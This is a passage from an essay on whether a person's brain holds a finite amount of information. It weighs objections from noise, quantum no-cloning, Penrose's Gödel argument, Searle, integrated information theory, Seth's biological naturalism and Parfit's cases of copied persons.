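Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that the result of the first t steps depends only on a number of digits proportional to t. A brain that took a thousand steps a second for 80 years would take 2.5 × 10¹² steps. So even if its quantities had infinitely many digits, its behaviour over a lifetime would depend on only finitely many of them. But each quantity could have trillions of relevant digits, in which case the estimates based on synapses would be far too low.

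### What noise does to the digits

Real voltages aren't exact, so the doubling procedure can read only a limited number of binary digits from a weight. An error of one part in a billion in the weight doubles at every step, and after 30 steps it is as big as the digit being read. Making the weight a thousand times more accurate adds only ten readable digits.

The same is true of any analogue signal. If the noise follows a bell curve, Shannon's formula gives the most information that a single reading can carry:

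bits = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

Here S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Power goes up with the square of the voltage, so if the signal voltage typically varies by a hundred times as much as the noise voltage, S/N is 10,000 and a reading carries at most 6.6 bits. If the noise voltage were a thousand times smaller, a reading could carry up to 16.6 bits. An analogue signal could carry infinitely many bits only if it had no noise, and anything at body temperature has some. Bartol and colleagues used the same reasoning to get 4.7 bits for synapses, treating the mismatch between paired synapses as the noise.

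Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any amount of such noise, however small, destroys the extra power of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. They required a network to give the right answer with a probability that stays some fixed margin above one half. In outline, the proof runs:

1. Noise makes the network's state uncertain, so each possible input leads to a cloud of probable states instead of a single point.
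2. If the clouds from two inputs overlap almost completely, the network will react in almost the same way to whatever comes next. It can't reliably give different answers.
3. The states all lie within a bounded region, and noise blurs every cloud. Only a finite number of clouds can therefore be different enough to matter.
4. The network can reliably remember only a finite number of different things about its past, so a digital machine with a fixed memory can do the same job.

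With the most common kinds of noise, the networks are weaker still. Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that a network with bell-curve noise can't reliably determine whether a long enough string of digits began with a zero. Such noise can always move the network from any state to any other, so the influence of the first digit shrinks at every step and eventually becomes too small to detect. The network can respond reliably only to a limited number of the most recent digits.

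Noisy networks and brains can still be good computers. A laptop's memory is finite too. A noisy network may be able to store an enormous number of things, and the first digit may take longer than a lifetime to fade. The theorems show only that exact values can't give a brain unlimited reliable memory, or any reliable ability that every digital machine lacks.

The later digits could still affect behaviour, even though the brain couldn't use them to store anything. A ball balanced on a ridge may roll left or right because of a difference too small for anyone to measure. If brains sometimes amplify tiny differences in this way, two brains that match to a hundred digits could behave differently.

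In the same chapter, Kurzweil answers the argument from continuous quantities by saying that digital computers can simulate analogue processes to any desired accuracy. That is correct for a short simulation but doesn't guarantee that a copy will follow the original for years. As with brain emulation, the copy might only have to stay within the range of the original's own noise. Whether this is good enough depends on where the original's unpredictability comes from, which is the subject of Aaronson's objection.

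### States nobody can copy

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, suggests in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a person might be impossible to copy even if the information in them is finite. He starts from the no-cloning theorem, the result that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination a(0) + b(1), where a and b are numbers that determine the probability of each result when someone measures it. Suppose a machine copies the two definite states correctly onto a blank qubit, turning 0 into 0,0 and 1 into 1,1. Quantum mechanics treats each part of a combination separately, so the machine must turn a(0) + b(1) into

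a(0,0) + b(1,1)

Two independent copies of the original would instead be

a²(0,0) + ab(0,1) + ab(1,0) + b²(1,1)

These match only if a or b is zero, in which case the qubit was already in a definite state. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because the result is only 0 or 1 and the measurement destroys the combination.

Even a quantum brain would contain a finite amount of retrievable information. The amplitudes a and b that describe a qubit can have endless digits, but Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can retrieve more than n bits from a message stored in n qubits.

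Whether the no-cloning theorem matters for people depends on what kind of detail makes them who they are. The size of a synapse is a classical quantity that can be measured without changing it much. If wiring and synapse strengths are enough, the theorem is irrelevant. Kycia similarly argues in *Information and brain* that the result of a brain-copying thought experiment depends on whether brains store information in classical or quantum form.

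Aaronson considers the possibility that classical details aren't enough to copy a person, because quantum events inside nerve cells sometimes grow until they change what the person does. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't make that person impossible to copy in the sense he means, because a copy could draw its own random numbers with the same probabilities.

Aaronson therefore needs a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which nobody can know even the probabilities. He calls it Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them. It would come from "freebits", qubits whose states date back to the early universe and which nothing has measured or recorded since. *Can computers become conscious?*, his 2016 reply to Roger Penrose, explains why they have to be so old. Someone who knew everything that had led up to a decision could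 predict it and copy the person who made it, so preventing this requires ignorance that goes back to the early universe.

He also says he would be proved wrong if someone asked a person to write a paper, then opened an envelope that already contained the same paper. Because quantum events are partly random, a fairer test would check over many trials whether a program produces papers with the right probabilities. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a similar game from one of his talks, in which a computer tries to predict a person's choices. Setting up the computer would first require scanning the person's brain, and the no-cloning theorem prevents a perfect scan.

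Aaronson says nobody knows whether the computer would lose, and that this is a factual question about brains. He claims that if people can't be copied, they have a firmer identity than programs do, because nobody could duplicate them, back them up or rerun them from an earlier state. Quantum teleportation could still send such a person to Mars, because it destroys the original state during the transfer.

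Aaronson's position is consistent with most of the information-content argument. He holds that the number of freebits is finite and sees no barrier to a digital "mockup" that behaves much like a particular person. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity Is Far*, he wrote that uploading people to computers is compatible with all known laws of physics, though he doubted it would happen before 2045 or even 2300.

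The no-cloning theorem applies to a single unknown state, and Gidney (2016) argues that a patient copier might get around it. Quantum information can affect someone's behaviour only by interacting with the rest of the world, and each interaction reveals something about it. Someone who watched for long enough might therefore learn the state and make another. He adds that this fails if new unknown states keep arriving, or if the brain is entangled with something outside the copier's control. Aaronson's proposal survives because freebits would have to keep arriving as new unknown states, but it requires a supply that lasts a lifetime, and nobody has shown that the brain has one.

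Kurzweil raises a different objection. He points out in the chapter that his quantum state changed greatly while he was writing a sentence. He grants that this may have made him a different person, but argues that a copy based on his state a minute earlier would still pass a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a person is one exact quantum state, because on that view no one would remain the same person for even a second. It is less effective against Aaronson, who accepts that people change. He asks whether anyone could make a second Kurzweil who would go on to do what the first one does. Passing a Turing test wouldn't settle the question, since a good mockup could pass one too.

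### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, denies that any program could do what a human mind does, however much memory it has. He put the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A simplified version runs:

1. Suppose some program F can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can see to be true.
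2. Gödel proved that if F is consistent (never proves a contradiction) and covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement, G, that F can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can see something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first step.

Most critics reject the third step because mathematicians can't always see whether a set of rules is consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had spent years trying to base arithmetic. Aaronson says he is very confident that the standard rules of arithmetic are consistent, but has no idea about some of the more exotic additions to set theory. He reaches such judgements by fallible trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program from doing the same. Turing made essentially this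 reply in 1950, when he noted that nobody expects people to be infallible either.

If a human mathematician is equivalent to a consistent program, Gödel's theorem implies that the mathematician can't prove that the program is consistent. This is hardly surprising, because a program with all the abilities of a mathematician would probably be far too long and messy for anyone to check.

By 2016 Penrose preferred an argument from evolution. He suggested that an algorithm for producing mathematical truths would have been no help against sabre-toothed tigers, so natural selection must have given people a general understanding, which he thinks no algorithm can have. Aaronson replied that claims about what couldn't have evolved have a poor record. The argument also seems to assume its conclusion. A general ability to reason would have helped early humans whether or not a program could have it, so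 the fact that it evolved isn't evidence that it can't be computed.

Penrose's argument also requires a physical process that no computer can simulate, and known physics doesn't include one. A conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, though often very slowly. Penrose therefore proposes that gravity changes quantum mechanics in a way no program can calculate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

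Kurzweil replied that he knew of no evidence for quantum computing in microtubules, and that if it existed, engineers could build machines that do it too. The second point may well be right, but such a machine wouldn't be a digital computer, and counting bits or operations would be little help in predicting when it might arrive. Aaronson also sees no evidence for Penrose's physics, but he credits Penrose with being almost the only AI sceptic to name a physical property that would make brains different from computers.

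Even if Penrose is right, the information in a brain could be finite. A program can print any finite string, so a finite record of a brain's state is always computable. Penrose denies that a program could reproduce everything the brain can do with that information. Strictly, this requires an unlimited range of questions, because a table of answers can cover any finite set of them. Aaronson imagines a table with someone's responses to every possible conversation of up to five minutes, which would be finite but too large to fit in the observable universe. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, five minutes of typing is 3,000 bits, so there are about 10⁹⁰³ possible messages, while the universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.

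### Nicolelis and Cicurel's electric fields

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue most directly against a finite count. Their 2015 book *The Relativistic Brain* argues that the brain is partly digital and partly analogue. Nerve cells send pulses, which either happen or don't. The pulses also create electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously, spread through the tissue and influence when other cells fire. Nicolelis and Cicurel hold that these fields combine the brain's activity into a whole and contain information that no string of bits can express. They call this Gödelian information and conclude that no digital machine can capture or simulate it.

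Part of this is well supported. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues reported that electric fields in slices of rat brain changed the voltage of nerve cells by less than half a millivolt, but could still shift the timing of the cells' pulses. A model that leaves out these fields could therefore get some of the timing wrong.

The step from continuous fields to inexpressible information is much weaker. Engineers who design aerials and electric motors routinely simulate electromagnetic fields on digital computers by dividing space and time into small steps. Smaller steps give more accurate answers. A field can influence a nerve cell only by changing the cell's voltage, which is noisy, so Shannon's formula limits how much information gets through. The results of Maass and Orponen also apply if the fields are part of a noisy system with a bounded range of states. To get around these results,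 Nicolelis and Cicurel would have to show that brains reliably do something that depends on digits below the noise, and they offer no experiment that shows this.

A critic can still argue that simulating a field isn't the same as having one. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies objections to conscious machines, and distinguishes the claim that consciousness needs an ability no program can have from the claim that it needs an analogue process, which a digital computer can only imitate. The second claim is about experience, so it could be true even if a person contains a finite number of bits and a computer could simulate their behaviour perfectly.

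### What each objection denies

| Objection | Is the information finite? | Could someone copy it? | Could a digital computer reproduce what the person can do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain uses exact real values | No | No, since any measurement stops after some number of digits | Not in general |
| Aaronson's freebits | Yes | No | Roughly, but without matching what this person goes on to do |
| Penrose | It can be | He doesn't need to deny it | No |
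| Nicolelis and Cicurel | No, because bits can't express all of it | Not as bits | No |

Only the first and last objections are to the claim that a brain has a finite N, and noise is a strong answer to both. Tipler was probably right that a person is one of a finite number of possibilities, at least if small enough differences don't count. But he would have to run all of them to be sure of including Fredric Kurzweil, and he still couldn't tell which one was Kurzweil.

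Penrose's objection, if correct, would weaken the information-content argument the most, because a digital computer could pass any threshold for memory or speed and still be unable to do everything a person does. Aaronson's objection would weaken it much less, because a machine could still have general mental abilities once the hardware and software allow, though no amount of storage would make it possible to copy a living person.

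## Does a count of bits measure a self?

If Tipler was right, a complete description of a person fits into a finite number of bits. Many critics think this number is like a person's weight, which an engineer can use to decide how strong to make a lift but not to learn who is riding in it. They disagree about what the count of bits leaves out.

### Shannon set meaning aside

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined information for engineers who had to send messages cheaply over noisy lines. He noted that messages often have a meaning and called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer needs to know only which messages the sender might choose and how likely each one is:

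H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

H is the average information in a message, in bits, and each p is the probability of one possible message. If a woman is equally likely to accept or refuse a proposal of marriage, her answer carries one bit, the same amount as a coin toss to decide who washes up.

Estimates of what synapses store have the same limitation. Samavat and colleagues calculated the bits per synapse from how common each size of synapse was. If someone could shuffle the strengths of all the synapses in a living brain, every size would be exactly as common as before and the calculation would give the same total, but the person would be gone. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, makes the more general point that Shannon's measure quantifies uncertainty and applies to almost anything, without assuming that it processes information.

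Hayles made this the centre of her criticism of Moravec in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She begins with a scene from his *Mind Children* in which a robot surgeon strips away a patient's brain layer by layer and copies it into a computer, where the patient wakes up. She asks how an intelligent person could come to believe that a mind can leave its body in this way. She argues that Shannon and Wiener, to suit their work, defined information as a pattern that stays the same when it moves from one material to another, and that later writers treated this choice about measurement as a discovery about minds.

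The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed an alternative at the time, which was to measure information by the change it makes in whoever receives it. This would have kept meaning in the theory, but an engineer would have had to measure the state of each listener's mind, and Shannon's definition was much easier to use.

Hayles's history explains why the pattern view came to seem natural, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Moravec could agree with her that information always needs some physical form, and reply that a computer provides one. Her criticism works better against the narrower inference that a computer could hold a person because it could hold the bits in their brain. Shannon defined information so that the number of bits doesn't depend on the material, so having room for the bits is no evidence that a computer could hold the person.

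A supporter could also count only the bits that are about something. Shannon's mutual information measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An intact brain contains a good deal of information about its owner's childhood, while a shuffled one contains almost none. But a family photograph album also contains some, so mutual information can distinguish a mind from noise but not from a record of a life.

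### Searle's chess room

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in 1999. He accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about the growth of computing power, but argued that this growth had nothing to do with consciousness.

Searle adapted his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, to chess. A man who doesn't know the game sits in a locked room. People pass him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he looks them up in a rule book and passes other symbols back. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and the rule book is a program good enough to win. People outside wrongly conclude that he understands chess. Searle argued that if following the program doesn't make the man understand chess, running it doesn't make a computer understand chess either.

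This argument does not depend on the size of the rule book or the man's speed, so Searle could grant Kurzweil's hardware forecasts and still conclude that more computing power "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

He thought Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with reproducing it. A perfect simulation of a stomach won't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. He also argued that whether a machine is computing at all depends on how somebody interprets it. Campero and colleagues give a simple example, an electronic gate that behaves like this:

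| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 volts when at least one input is. The number of bits is the same under both readings. Searle argues that computation depends on such a reading but a person's consciousness doesn't, so consciousness can't consist of computation.

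Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked a "distorted caricature" of his book. He said he had discussed Deep Blue to contrast how people and machines play chess, not to show that the machine was more intelligent. His main argument, in excerpts that Angelica (2001) posted to a mailing list, was that by Searle's reasoning the human brain doesn't understand anything either. A nerve cell responds to chemicals without knowing what they mean, just as the man responds to symbols, so if a part's ignorance proved that the whole was ignorant, nobody would understand chess.

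This is a version of the systems reply, the view that the man doesn't understand chess but the whole room does. In an earlier exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the reply as an unmysterious distinction between levels. Searle found it absurd that a room could understand anything. But the picture of a man with a book may mislead people about the scale of the process, and few people have reliable intuitions about a room that works at that scale. At Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a man who followed one rule a second would need about three million years to do what a brain does in one second.

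Searle responded to the comparison with nerve cells by saying that brains do more than manipulate symbols, because they cause consciousness through specific biological processes. He thought people might build a conscious machine from other materials if it reproduced the brain's causal powers. So he and Kurzweil disagreed about whether running the right program is enough to reproduce those powers.

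The answer depends on whether consciousness is more like digestion or arithmetic. A comment in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, an online discussion, points out that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator does add. Playing chess seems to be like adding, since a simulated player can beat you. It is much less obvious that feeling pain is like adding, and neither Searle's Chinese room nor the calculator example shows whether it is.

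The gate is less of a problem for Kurzweil. People can relabel its voltages freely because its output controls nothing, whereas the signals leaving a brain move muscles. Philosophers such as David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that a system runs a program only if its parts affect one another in the right way, and would do so even in situations that never arise. A supporter of Kurzweil can say that consciousness depends on this pattern of causes, which is the same whether someone calls the gate AND or OR.

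### The same bits, connected differently

Searle never said which causal powers produce consciousness. The psychiatrist Giulio Tononi proposed an exact answer, integrated information theory (IIT). According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi called the measure of this Φ (phi).

Two tiny machines show the idea. Each has two units that can be on or off, and both units update at every tick of a clock. In the Keep machine, each unit repeats its own last state. In the Swap machine, each unit takes the other's last state. Now suppose that someone cuts each machine down the middle and replaces any signal that used to cross the cut with random noise:

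| | Keep | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What the present state reveals about the next | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What it still reveals after the cut | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lost because of the cut | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The last row is a simplified version of Φ. In the current theory, Φ also depends on what caused the present state, and it is calculated for the cut that makes the least difference. The Keep machine is really two separate machines, so cutting it makes no difference. A million units that each kept their own state would store a million bits and still have a Φ of zero.

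Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the IIT literature. Three circuits, each with three on-off units, count incoming signals and produce an output after the eighth. Each circuit has eight possible states, or three bits, and all three step through those states in the same order, but they are wired differently. One is highly integrated, another is less so, and the last consists of two nearly independent pieces, so its Φ as a whole is zero. According to IIT, the circuits differ in consciousness even though they behave identically and have the same storage capacity.

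The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who helped develop integrated information theory, applies it to computers in Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?* He argues that the transistors and wires of a digital computer have a tiny Φ, whether the machine is calculating taxes or simulating a brain. In his view, a faithful simulation of a dead woman's brain would talk like her and have her memories but feel nothing. But he thinks computers with circuits built like a nervous system could in principle be conscious.

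Chalmers has asked why the program doesn't count, since its parts can be highly integrated. Campero and colleagues answer that the program acts only through physical components such as the processor, which remain poorly integrated. If Koch is right, Buttazzo's 5 million gigabytes of memory would not bring a PC any closer to self-awareness.

But IIT is one of the most disputed theories in the field. One problem is that a network without loops always has a Φ of zero, and engineers can unroll a network with loops into one without them. A three-unit network running for ten steps becomes thirty units in ten layers, with the same behaviour over those steps. The unrolled network has ten times the storage but, according to IIT, none of the original's consciousness. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could confirm such a difference, because both networks would give the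 same answer to every question, including whether they are conscious.

Aaronson objected from the other direction in 2014, showing that a simple grid of logic gates could have a larger Φ than a human brain, though it does nothing anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Φ is also impossible to calculate for any real brain, because a full calculation would have to compare all the ways to divide the brain's nerve cells into two groups. Even for a worm with 302 nerve cells, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. In 2023, a group of 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Other researchers, including some who reject the theory, thought this was unfair.

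The largest test so far appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. It compared IIT with its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each predicted. Researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Activity there lasted as long as the picture did, but the researchers didn't find sustained synchrony. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing.

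Neither theory did well in this test, and the results reveal little about computers. The researchers tested where and when activity occurs in human brains, but they didn't measure Φ. Even if a theory is right about the back of the cortex, it could be wrong about silicon. Koch's conclusion about computers therefore still depends mainly on the assumptions from which Tononi derived integrated information theory.

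### What a living brain does

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His main argument against counting bits is that brains have no sharp division between hardware and software. For example, nitric oxide carries signals between nerve cells by spreading through their membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some nerve cells also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signals would help keep them alive as well as carry messages to other cells.

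Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used a process like natural selection to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits depended on how far their components were from the chip's power supply. Others worked only at a particular room temperature. The file that configured a chip specified every connection, but it left out the temperature that the circuit relied on. A list of all the synapses in a brain might similarly leave out physical conditions that the brain relies on.

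Seth also draws on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who calls ordinary software "immortal" because it gives the same results on a new machine after the old one breaks. This requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Seth thinks brains probably don't compute this way because they are so efficient. If they compute at all, they may do "mortal computation", which can't be separated from the particular hardware that does it. There would then be no program to move to a computer, however much memory the computer had.

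His positive case connects consciousness with staying alive:

1. The brain perceives by predicting the signals from its senses and correcting its errors.
2. It uses the same method to regulate the body, so that it can keep things like temperature and blood pressure within safe limits. Emotions are experiences of how this is going.
3. The regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A computer doesn't have to do anything to go on existing.
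4. Consciousness may therefore depend on being a living thing with something to lose.

Seth doesn't claim to have proved this. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely if machines develop along current lines, and more plausible if they become more like brains or living things. He also allows that life might be possible without carbon.

Some people who share Seth's conclusion dislike his argument for it. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the emphasis on biology but denies that animals act in order to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can spend years safely in his den, where little surprises him, but he has to leave it to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they chose the right moment. Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action, not the other way round. His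 examples are a problem for the argument's first two steps if Seth means them to explain everything an animal does, but prediction could still explain perception.

A harder problem, which Kleiner raises in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is that engineers are already building systems that predict their inputs, use continuous signals or depend on particular hardware. If one of these properties is enough for consciousness, a machine may soon be conscious. If Seth's supporters instead choose a property that machines still lack, they will have to choose another each time engineers build it into a machine. *Diverse Intelligence* similarly argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it very unlikely that anyone can convincingly separate the materials that can support consciousness from those that can't.

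These replies don't affect Seth's claim that a brain's function may be inseparable from its chemistry. Researchers could test that claim by checking brains for the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation would need. Seth mentions methods that measure whether small-scale detail improves predictions of a system's large-scale activity. If adding such detail always improves the predictions, forecasters have counted too few bits.

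### Otto's notebook

Bateson's question about the blind man's cane also applies to memory. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, which he always carries and automatically trusts, so he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

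If they are right, a scan of Otto's brain leaves out the beliefs in his notebook. A 200-page notebook with 3,000 characters per page, at 8 bits per character, would hold 4.8 million bits, about half of one per cent of Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. But without it, a copy of Otto's brain couldn't find the museum.

Critics reply that a notebook is a tool that Otto's mind uses, and that using something doesn't make it part of you. Partly to meet this objection, Clark and Chalmers require the information to be constantly available, easy to reach and automatically trusted. These conditions exclude most of a library, but it isn't clear whether they exclude a phone. If a phone counts as part of its owner, so might everything the owner regularly looks up with it, and the number of bits in a person could change whenever the phone gained or lost its connection.

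Kurzweil has similarly conceded that the part of the universe he considers "myself" isn't clear-cut. He identifies only a little with his toes and even less with the contents of his large intestine, and he adds that people often feel that those they love are part of them. This makes an exact count difficult, but a forecaster can choose a boundary and copy everything inside it.

### A million copies

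Searle asked Kurzweil what would happen if someone made a million copies of himself. Would they all be him, and which of them would own his house? Counting bits doesn't help answer these questions. Measured by description length, a million identical people contain hardly more information than one, because the shortest description of them is the description of one plus an instruction to repeat it a million times. That adds only about 20 bits for the number and a few more for the instruction.

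What the copies say can't settle the matter, either. In a panel discussion published in Partisan Review, Kurzweil imagined what his scanned copy would say. It would remember growing up in Queens and walking into the scanner, and be delighted that the technology worked. The original, if the scanner had left him unharmed, would remember the same childhood and say that nothing had happened.

Derek Parfit, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the most influential treatment of such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of them, the two halves of his brain go into two different bodies. He assumes that either half alone could support his memories and character:

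1. If surgeons transplanted only the left half and destroyed the right, Parfit would survive. People have survived the loss of half their brain.
2. If they transplanted both halves, there would be two people, Lefty and Righty. They could live in different countries and never meet, so they aren't the same person as each other.
3. Parfit can't be identical to both. If he were Lefty and he were also Righty, Lefty would be Righty.
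4. Nothing favours one of them over the other, so he is neither.
5. But his relation to Lefty is exactly what it was in the first step, when he survived. The success of a second transplant can't turn survival into something as bad as death.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity. It matters that someone in the future has the right connections to you, such as your memories, intentions and character. Several future people could have these connections to you, although only one could be identical to you.

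The main alternative is that a person can't survive as two, and that this is a real loss. Someone who takes this view can insist that a self is an individual living body or brain, or has a soul, but must then explain why the success of the right-hand transplant should affect what happens to Lefty. David Lewis tried to keep identity without accepting the loss by suggesting that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation. This is logically consistent, but it makes the number of people in a room depend on what surgeons do later.

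Moravec's version of the pattern view is blunter than Parfit's. In *Mind Children* he defined a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, and wrote that "the rest is mere jelly". On this view, copying a person is like printing a second copy of a novel. Both copies are the novel, and burning one doesn't destroy the story. Once the copies have different experiences they become different people, as Wiener accepted when he wrote about an individual who forks. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, copies that spent one waking day apart would each remember about 115,000 bits that the other didn't. That is about a ten-thousandth of what an adult knows, so the copies would plainly be two people even though the content of their minds was nearly the same.

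Another of Parfit's cases makes this hard to accept. A scanner on Earth sends his pattern to Mars, where a machine builds a copy, but the scanner leaves the original alive with a damaged heart and a few days to live. He can talk to his copy, who promises to look after his wife and children and to finish his book. Parfit argued that having the copy live on is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted this was hard to believe. Most people in his position would probably be glad that someone would look after their children, but still be afraid of dying.

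Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist", but he has the same reaction in *The Singularity Is Near*. He imagines waking up to hear that technicians have copied his mind and no longer need his old body, and he suspects he would find a flaw in their reasoning. He also points out that if doctors replaced his brain a little at a time, he would apparently survive every step, yet end up exactly like the copy. He leaves this puzzle unresolved.

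Campero and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which someone gradually splits a computer in two, for instance by sliding an insulator down the middle of every wire. Both halves then run the same program. If running it produces one experience, there should now be two, but it's hard to say when the second began. Some philosophers take this as evidence that running a program can't be enough for consciousness. Others accept that experiences, like selves, may not always come in whole numbers.

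### Functionalism's reply

A functionalist can agree with most of this and still defend the count. They can reply that it sets a minimum size for a machine that could run a mind, just as a passenger's weight sets a minimum capacity for a lift, and that nobody meant to define a mind as a number of bits.

The reply can be made exact. Suppose a system's past can leave it in any of M conditions that differ in how it would respond to at least some future events. A machine that reproduces its behaviour must have at least M different states. If two different pasts left the machine in the same state, it would respond in the same way after both, and at least once it would be wrong. The machine therefore needs a memory of at least

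log₂ M bits

Each counting circuit, for example, has to keep track of how many signals it has received, from 0 to 7, so M is 8 and the minimum is 3 bits. The same minimum applies to any device that does the job, whatever its material or Φ.

Counting this way answers Hayles's objection about noise, because random bits don't increase M unless they change what the system does. It also makes it clearer which published figure to use. Landauer's 10⁹ bits is a rough minimum for a machine that knows everything a particular adult knows.

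The reply is correct, but it weakens the forecast considerably. PCs passed 10⁹ bits decades ago, so that minimum can't be used to predict when artificial minds will appear, and the higher figures that give later dates aren't known to be minimums.

The functionalist needs a separate argument for consciousness, and the best known is neural replacement. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace one of your nerve cells with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the cell did, and you notice no difference. They go on until your whole brain is silicon. Since every part does what it did before, you keep saying that you feel fine. Chalmers argues that it would be very strange if your experience had faded while you went on sincerely describing it.

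Seth gives two replies. The first, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that the argument assumes its conclusion, because if consciousness depends on the material, something does happen to it as the cells are replaced. The second is that no chip could do everything a cell does, because of effects like those of nitric oxide. The second reply may be true, but a functionalist can accept it, because it would show that silicon is a poor material for copying these functions, not that something other than function matters.

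Block's reply is more serious, but it conflicts with the idea that consciousness plays an important part in how a mind works. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, asks readers to imagine two systems that are equally good at learning, planning, cooperating and describing themselves, of which only one is conscious. Anyone who believes this is possible has to give up that idea. Koch faces the same difficulty. His simulated woman would write moving letters about her grief, and the explanation of how she came to write them would include no feelings. The real woman's letters are supposed to be different, even though her nerve cells produced them by the same steps.

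### Which objections would rule out digital minds?

Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections by how much they would prove. They put six in the strongest group, which would make consciousness in a digital machine impossible. Another three would make it unlikely or impractical. The other five would show that consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital machine might still have that something. This is what some of them would mean for the count:

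| Objection | Could a digital machine be conscious? | What happens to the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness depends on chaotic interactions with the world that no program can reproduce | No | No number is large enough |
| The brain's analogue processing is essential | No | It counts the wrong kind of process |
| Integrated information theory | No, on ordinary digital hardware | It has no bearing on consciousness |
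| The computation takes too long to be practical | In principle | The usual figures are far too low |
| Biological complexity, as Seth describes it | Unlikely | It leaves out much of what matters |
| The physical timing of events matters | Yes | Storage isn't enough without the right speed |

The last row is a problem for Buttazzo, who thought a very slow machine could be conscious. Campero and colleagues quote the philosopher Derek Shiller, who asks what happens if someone pauses a computer halfway through an experience and restarts it a thousand years later. Either the experience lasts a thousand years or the machine feels nothing in between, and the number of bits is the same in both cases.

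Searle's argument could fit in more than one place in the scheme, because it can be read as an objection to all computation or only to programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Shannon's neglect of meaning, Otto's notebook and Parfit's copies aren't among the 14. They show only that the number of bits doesn't determine what the bits are about, where a person ends or how many people there are, and they give no reason to think that a digital machine couldn't be conscious.

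Campero and colleagues also sort the objections by subject. Only three concern what a machine can do, and the other 11 concern how it does it or what it is made of. Those 11 therefore matter for predicting whether a machine will feel something, but not for predicting whether it will be as capable as a person.
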